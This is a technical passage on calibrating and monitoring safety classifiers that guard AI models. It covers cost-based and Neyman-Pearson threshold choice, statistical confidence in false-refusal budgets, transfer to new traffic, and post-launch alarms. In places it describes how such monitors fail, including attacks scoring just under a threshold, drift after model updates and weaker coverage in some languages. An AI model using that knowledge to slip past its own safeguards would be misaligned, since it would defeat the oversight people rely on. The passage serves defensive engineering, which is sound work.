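$$\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}\, \Delta\text{ASR} + (1-\pi)\, c_{\text{refusal}}\, \Delta\text{FRR} = 0$$

so points of equal cost lie on a straight line with slope

$$\frac{\Delta\text{ASR}}{\Delta\text{FRR}} = -\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{refusal}}}{\pi\, c_{\text{miss}}}$$

With $\pi$ at 0.1%, the slope is about −5 if a miss is as bad as 200 false refusals and about −1 if it is as bad as 1,000. At a slope of −5, an extra percentage point of FRR is worthwhile only if it lowers the ASR by more than five points. The first measured point that a line of this slope touches as it moves up from the lower left corner has the lowest expected loss. This works only with linear axes, because lines of equal expected loss are curved on a logarithmic or normal-deviate scale.

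Moving along the convex hull from B3 to A2, then to B1, then to A1 lowers the ASR by 6.25, 1.4 and 0.6 points per point of added FRR. At this base rate, the best choice depends on how many false refusals are as bad as one miss. B3 is best if the number is below about 160, A2 if it is between about 160 and 714, B1 if it is between about 714 and 1,665, and A1 if it is higher. B2 is never the best choice because it is off the hull.

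The base rate $\pi$, the ASR and the false refusal rate have to use the same unit. If the ASR is the share of goals reached within ten attempts, $\pi$ should be the share of users or conversations with such a goal, and false refusals should be counted per user or conversation too.

Some common rules implicitly weight misses against false refusals. *Youden's index* picks the threshold with the lowest sum of miss rate and false positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses it to choose what it calls the optimal threshold for its guardrail classifiers. The rule implies a slope of −1, so anyone who follows it treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false refusal at a base rate of 0.1%, and 99 times as bad at 1%.

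*Beyond Red-Teaming* also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, equal to the lowest score of any known harmful item, so that the classifier misses none of them. This rule accepts any number of false refusals to avoid one miss, and the threshold depends on a single item. If that item has a wrong label or an unusual score, the classifier may block a large share of harmless requests. The rule also doesn't guarantee a miss rate of zero on new attacks. With 500 known attacks, the next one from the same source still has about a 1 in 500 chance of scoring below the threshold, and an attacker who is trying to get a low score will succeed more often.

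### Rare catastrophes

For spam or insults, an operator can probably estimate how much worse a miss is than a false refusal to within a factor of a few. For help with a biological weapon, the estimate depends on the chance that one harmful answer leads to a disaster, and nobody has data on that. Suppose a disaster would be as bad as a trillion false refusals, and the chance that a given harmful answer causes one is between one in a billion and one in a million. The expected harm from a miss is then equal to the harm from between 1,000 and a million false refusals.

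With $\pi$ at 0.1%, B1 is the best choice at the lower figure. At the upper figure, no point in the table is best, because refusing everything is better than A1 once a miss counts for more than about 48,000 false refusals. A full sweep would include stricter thresholds than A1, but they would only change the point at which refusing everything becomes better.

The base rate is uncertain too. If one miss counts as much as 1,000 false refusals, B3 is the best choice at a base rate of 0.01% and A1 is the best at 1%, so a tenfold error in either direction from an estimate of 0.1% changes the choice. An operator cannot easily infer the base rate from the share of requests blocked, because the FRR is also uncertain. If A2 blocks 1.1% of real traffic and its true FRR is between 0.76% and 1.32%, the base rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.36%.

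Reading a sample of the blocked requests gives a better estimate of the base rate of attacks. If the classifier blocks 1.1% of requests, 9% of those are attacks, and it catches 96% of attacks, the base rate is about 1.1% × 0.09 / 0.96, or 0.1%. But the 96% was measured on test attacks, and kinds of attack that the classifier never catches do not appear among the blocked requests.

Despite these problems, the calculation is useful for checking a decision. An operator who runs A2 at a base rate of 0.1% is acting as if one miss were as bad as between 160 and 714 false refusals. That ratio may be far too high for a classifier against spam, and it is probably too low for one against weapons.

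Separate thresholds for each kind of harm also help. Ovalle and colleagues' Iris Content Guard returns a score for each of 14 harm categories, so a team can set a strict threshold for weapons and a lax one for insults. But the false refusals add up, and fourteen thresholds that each refuse 0.1% of harmless requests could together refuse up to 1.4%. A team can also set a stricter threshold if it sends flagged requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology queries, because this inconveniences the user less than ending the conversation.

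### Fixing a refusal budget

The second method, which statisticians call the *Neyman–Pearson* approach, sets a limit on one error rate and minimizes the other. It needs neither a base rate nor a numerical weight for misses. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* lists it alongside expected cost as one of the most widely used criteria, and notes that the approach treats the base rate as unknown.

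An FRR budget is practical because a product team can more easily decide how many complaints it will tolerate than quantify the harm of a catastrophe. A measured FRR is also likely to be more reliable than a measured ASR, because benign prompts are plentiful and ordinary users do not adapt to the classifier.

A budget can exclude a point just outside it that has a much lower ASR. Raising the budget from 0.8% to 1% replaces B2 with A2 and lowers the ASR from 6% to 4%. Two more refusals per thousand harmless requests would cut successful attacks by a third, and most operators would want to know that before settling on 0.8%. A budget also puts no limit on the ASR, so the best point within it may still let through far too many attacks. For the most dangerous topics, it may make more sense to set a ceiling on the ASR and minimize refusals, although testing on old attacks can't guarantee that new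 ones will stay under the ceiling.

I would start from a budget and then check the price it implies.

 

### Meeting the budget with confidence

A2 refused 50 of 5,000 benign prompts, so its measured FRR is exactly 1% and within a 1% budget, but its true FRR is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this problem on 1,000 simulated datasets. For each, they chose the laxest cutoff that kept the measured false positive rate within 5%, and only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

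The operator can be 95% confident that the true FRR is below 1% if a classifier with a true FRR of 1% would produce the observed number of false refusals, or fewer, at most 5% of the time. The table shows the highest number that meets this condition.

| Benign prompts | Most refusals allowed | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.76% |
| 20,000 | 176 | 0.88% |

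With 5,000 prompts, A2 fails with 50 refusals. B2 also fails, with 40, because the one-sided 95% upper bound on its FRR is 1.04%. Only A3 and B3 pass, and the better of them has an ASR of 9%. A full sweep would find a setting of B with 38 refusals and an ASR probably just above B2's 6%, so requiring this level of confidence raises ASR by about two points compared with A2. More data would reduce that increase. If B2 still refused 0.8% of prompts, it would pass with about 7,000 of them.

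#### The order-statistic rule

Tong and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for setting the threshold. Score $n$ benign prompts that played no part in training, and sort the scores from lowest to highest, $T_{(1)} \le \dots \le T_{(n)}$. Block anything that scores above $T_{(k)}$. The chance that the true false positive rate exceeds the budget $\alpha$ is then at most

$$v(k) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\,\alpha^{i}(1-\alpha)^{n-i}$$

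The rule takes the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is no more than the accepted risk $\delta$, here 5%.

Let $q$ be the score that a share $\alpha$ of all benign prompts would exceed. The classifier goes over budget only if $T_{(k)}$ is below $q$, which means that at most $n-k$ of the $n$ scores are at or above $q$. Each score is that high with probability $\alpha$, so $v(k)$ is the binomial probability that $n-k$ or fewer scores are. With 5,000 prompts and a budget of 1%, $k$ is 4,962, which leaves 38 scores above the cutoff.

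```
allowed = -1
for r in 0, 1, 2, ...:
    if P(Binomial(n, budget) <= r) > 0.05: stop
    allowed = r

if allowed < 0: the sample is too small
else: block scores above the (allowed + 1)-th highest benign score
```

If the budget includes the model's own refusals, they count toward the 38 at every threshold. A model that refuses 39 of the 5,000 prompts by itself exceeds the budget even if the classifier blocks none.

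The smallest usable sample is the one in which no benign prompt scores above the cutoff. Its size is

$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

which is 299 for a budget of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that if blocking only above the highest benign score cannot guarantee the budget, no lower cutoff can.

The minimum test, 2,995 prompts with no refusals, is rarely enough in practice. A fixed classifier with a true FRR of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, would pass it only 22% of the time. Testing about 20,000 prompts and allowing up to 12 refusals would raise its chance of passing to 79%.

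#### A guarantee on average

Some methods offer a similar-sounding but weaker guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) uses *conformal calibration* to limit how often an email filter flags legitimate messages. The method adds a message's score to the calibration scores and flags the message if at most a share $\alpha$ of the combined scores are at least as high as its own. With 5,000 benign prompts and a limit of 1%, it allows 49 refusals instead of 38.

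The false positive rate then averages at most 1% over repeated calibration samples. But there is about a 48% chance that a threshold set from any one sample has a true rate above 1%. An operator who calibrates once and uses that threshold for a year probably wants the stricter rule.

Bista and colleagues also show that tied scores can keep a threshold from matching its false positive budget. When Claude Sonnet 4 estimated the probability that an email was phishing, it used only 11 different values. A threshold chosen for a 1% false positive rate on validation data gave 4.0% on test data. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain the fourfold overshoot. More likely, the cutoff fell on a value shared by many emails, and the filter flagged all of them. Conformal calibration brought the rate down to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o,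 which used 10 values, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the next available cutoff was far stricter than the budget required.

#### What the rule assumes

The rule needs correct labels. If ten of the 5,000 prompts labeled benign are really attacks with high scores, they take ten of the 38 places and push the threshold too high. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) develops a correction for this, which requires knowing roughly how often the labels are wrong. For a safety classifier, it is simpler to read the few dozen highest-scoring prompts and remove the attacks.

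The rule also needs independent prompts. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested a system that screens plans for editing human genomes. The system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.03% on its false refusal rate. But the plans came from three templates, and 280 of them came from the same template and differed only in gene name. Counting each template as one independent unit raises the bound to 63%. The paper reports both figures.

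A classifier for toxic proteins shows how little data can be behind a threshold. Its test set had 362 harmless proteins, so the false positive rate could change only in steps of 0.276 percentage points. The setting closest to 1% flagged four of them (1.105%), while staying at or below 1% allowed at most three (0.829%). The exact 95% confidence interval for four in 362 runs from 0.3% to 2.8%. Under the order-statistic rule, this sample supports a 1% limit only if the cutoff is at least as high as the highest of the 362 scores.

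### Separate data for choosing and reporting

Measuring a classifier's FRR requires benign prompts that were not used to set its threshold, because the threshold is fitted to the prompts used to choose it. For example, if three classifiers with continuous scores each get a threshold that refuses 38 of the same 5,000 benign prompts, all three will have an FRR of 0.76% on those prompts, even if their FRRs differ on other prompts.

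Bista and colleagues recommend a fixed order: train the classifier, validate it, freeze it, set the threshold on separate benign data, and only then deploy it. The reported rates come from a final set of benign prompts and attacks that nobody has used for any decision.

Using only half of the 5,000 prompts to set the threshold lowers the refusal rate the rule allows from 0.76% to 0.64%, or 16 refusals in 2,500. The classifier then has to run at a slightly laxer setting and will miss more attacks. Where benign prompts are easy to collect, collecting more is better than splitting a small set.

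Attacks are usually scarcer than benign prompts, which gives the budget method an advantage. It sets the threshold from benign prompts alone, so all the attacks remain available for measuring the ASR. Minimizing expected cost uses both kinds of prompt to set the threshold, so the ASR measured on the same attacks will be a little too low. The budget method loses its advantage if the operator also uses the attacks to choose the classifier with the lowest ASR from several within the budget.

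Choosing among several classifiers also weakens the guarantee on the FRR. If each of three classifiers has a 5% risk of exceeding the budget, the risk for the one the operator picks could be as high as 15%. Setting $\delta$ to 1.7% for each keeps that risk to about 5% but lowers the number of refusals allowed from 38 to about 35.

### Thresholds on new data

All these guarantees apply to new prompts from the same source. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, measured what happens when the source changes. They used seven vision-language models as safety classifiers and set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe items in one benchmark's training data. On that benchmark's test data, the average false positive rate was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on how they computed the score. The test set had about 1,260 safe items,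 so chance could account for most of the excess over 5%. On a second benchmark, the same thresholds flagged 16.2% to 17.4% of safe items, far more than chance could explain.

The researchers fitted corrections that made the scores match the true frequency of unsafe items more closely, then set thresholds in the same way, but this did not help. On the second benchmark, the false positive rates were 17.4% and 19.5%.

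The false positive rate at a fixed threshold can also change between curated prompts and real user prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was 12% to 27%, depending on the protected model. The small calibration set adds uncertainty, since 5% of 200 is only ten prompts, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference in content. The researchers recommend reporting the false positive rate on traffic like the operator's own, along with the detection rate for each kind of attack.

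The refusal rate can also fall in production. The three systems that Cunningham and colleagues had set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of production traffic. In the system with the lowest rate, the 0.1% applied to the second of two stages alone, so the first stage may have lowered the total further. Even so, systems with the same nominal setting had refusal rates that differed by a factor of two. An operator who had planned for 0.1% could have run all three at stricter thresholds and stopped more attacks.

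A *shadow deployment* avoids the transfer by measuring on live traffic. The classifier scores real requests but blocks nothing. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way for a month and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. An operator can also use this data to set the threshold. In a million requests, refusing the 500 with the highest scores gives a refusal rate of 0.05%. If the operator reads those 500 and finds that 100 are attacks, the FRR is about 0.04%.

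#### Checking each source

Before launch, an operator can test whether one threshold suits different kinds of traffic. *Gate AI* pools 16 public datasets and chooses one threshold that keeps the overall false positive rate within 1%. It then finds, for each dataset, the threshold that would give a 1% rate on that dataset alone. The common threshold probably transfers well if these thresholds are close to it. A wide spread means the common threshold is too strict for some sources and too lax for others.

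The check is noisy for small sources. NotInject, one of the 16 datasets, has 339 harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, so a 1% rate there depends on about three prompts. A more direct method is to apply the common threshold to each source and report its false positive rate with a confidence interval. *Gate AI*'s results imply that the detector flagged about nine of the 339 NotInject prompts, or 2.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 5.0%. The pooled rate was 1.0%, so reporting it alone would hide the higher rate on NotInject.

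For a deployed classifier, the natural sources are products, customer groups and languages. Tasawong and colleagues found that safety classifiers were worse at separating harmful from harmless text in Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the hardest. A threshold set on mostly English traffic could push the false refusal rate in one of these languages far over the budget while barely changing the overall rate.

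### How many blocked requests are attacks

Even a threshold that meets its budget may block mostly harmless requests. If $d$ is the share of attacks that the classifier blocks, the share of blocked requests that are attacks, or precision, is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)\,\text{FRR}}$$

The table gives this share for three points in the invented example, calculated as if the classifier did all the blocking and caught every attack that fails. This favors the classifier, because the model itself would stop some of those attacks.

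| Base rate | A1 | A2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 49% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 31% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, A2 blocks about ten harmless requests for every attack. When attacks are rare, the FRR must be below roughly the base rate for most blocked requests to be attacks.

Small changes in the FRR therefore matter a great deal. In Bista and colleagues' test at a base rate of 2%, lowering one filter's false positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.6% raised its precision from 71% to 78% and saved 25 needless reviews per 10,000 emails. At a base rate of 0.1%, the better setting would have a precision of only about 14% with the same error rates.

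A threshold with low precision can still be reasonable, because ten false refusals may be acceptable if they stop one attack. But low precision limits what else an operator should do in response to a block. With A2, suspending every account after a single block would punish about ten innocent users for each attacker. Waiting for several blocks helps, but people who work with dangerous subjects, such as toxicologists, will be blocked more often than others. Bista and colleagues vary the cutoff by action, with a lax one for human review and the strictest for automatic blocking, which they keep reversible.

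### Monitoring after launch

The share of requests blocked is the easiest quantity to monitor, both overall and for each product and language. An alarm on this share needs its own threshold. If a service receives a million requests a day and blocks 0.05% of them, it will average 500 blocks a day, with a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off falsely about once a year. With 20 separate alarms for different products and languages, a false alarm would occur every two or three weeks.

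Real traffic varies more than this because one persistent user can cause dozens of blocks, so the limits should come from the service's own history. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested similar alarms on models that predict medical risk, recommends no default setting for this reason. It advises first fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate, then calibrating the alarm on data from the population where the model is used. It also warns that an alarm with no false positives may react too slowly and leave a degraded model in use for longer.

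Small services have to pool data over longer periods to detect a change in the block rate. At the same block rate of 0.05%, a service with 10,000 requests a day would average five blocks a day and would see ten or more by chance about once a month. Over a month, a doubling from 150 blocks to 300 would be unmistakable.

The block rate could rise because there are more attacks or because harmless users have new interests, and it could fall because attackers have given up or have found a way to avoid being blocked. Reading a random sample of blocked requests every week helps show what caused a rise, and the results can be used to update the estimates of precision and the base rate.

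Missed attacks are much harder to find than false refusals. At a base rate of 0.1% and an ASR of 4%, only one request in 25,000 is a successful attack, so reading random unblocked requests is impractical. Better methods are to read requests that scored just below the threshold, run a slower and more accurate classifier over stored traffic, and keep paying red teamers. None of these gives an unbiased estimate of ASR, but each can reveal a kind of attack that the original test left out.

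#### When to measure again

Some changes should lead to a new measurement without waiting for an alarm:

- **The protected model changes.** This matters most for probes, which read the model's internal activity. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and their 1% thresholds fixed while replacing the model underneath. In the worst case the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In their first set of nine tests it at least doubled in eight. In a second set, with different kinds of update and a different input format, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one.
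- **The classifier or its instructions change.** Weng and colleagues reworded their classification prompt in 15 ways that kept the task the same. The probability that a model gave to "unsafe" for the same item varied between wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, which is enough to move many items across any threshold.
- **The traffic changes**, for example when the service adds a language, a large customer or the ability to use tools.
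- **A new kind of attack appears**, whether in public, in red-teaming or in the stored traffic.
- **The costs change.** A more capable model can give more dangerous answers, which raises the price of a miss even if both error rates stay the same.

Measures of ranking quality are a poor substitute for measuring attack success and false refusal rates. In Shire and Kim's tests, the area under the curve never changed by more than 0.0058, even when the false positive rate rose fifteenfold. The update had raised the scores of harmless prompts but changed their order relative to the attacks very little, so only the fixed threshold was wrong.

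That kind of drift is easy to repair. Shire and Kim rescored stored benign prompts with the new model and reset the threshold, which restored the false positive rate in all nine tests of the first set. This works only if the stored prompts resemble current traffic, so an operator should refresh them regularly. But resetting the threshold fixes only the FRR. The ASR may be higher or lower than before, and measuring it requires running attacks against the updated system.
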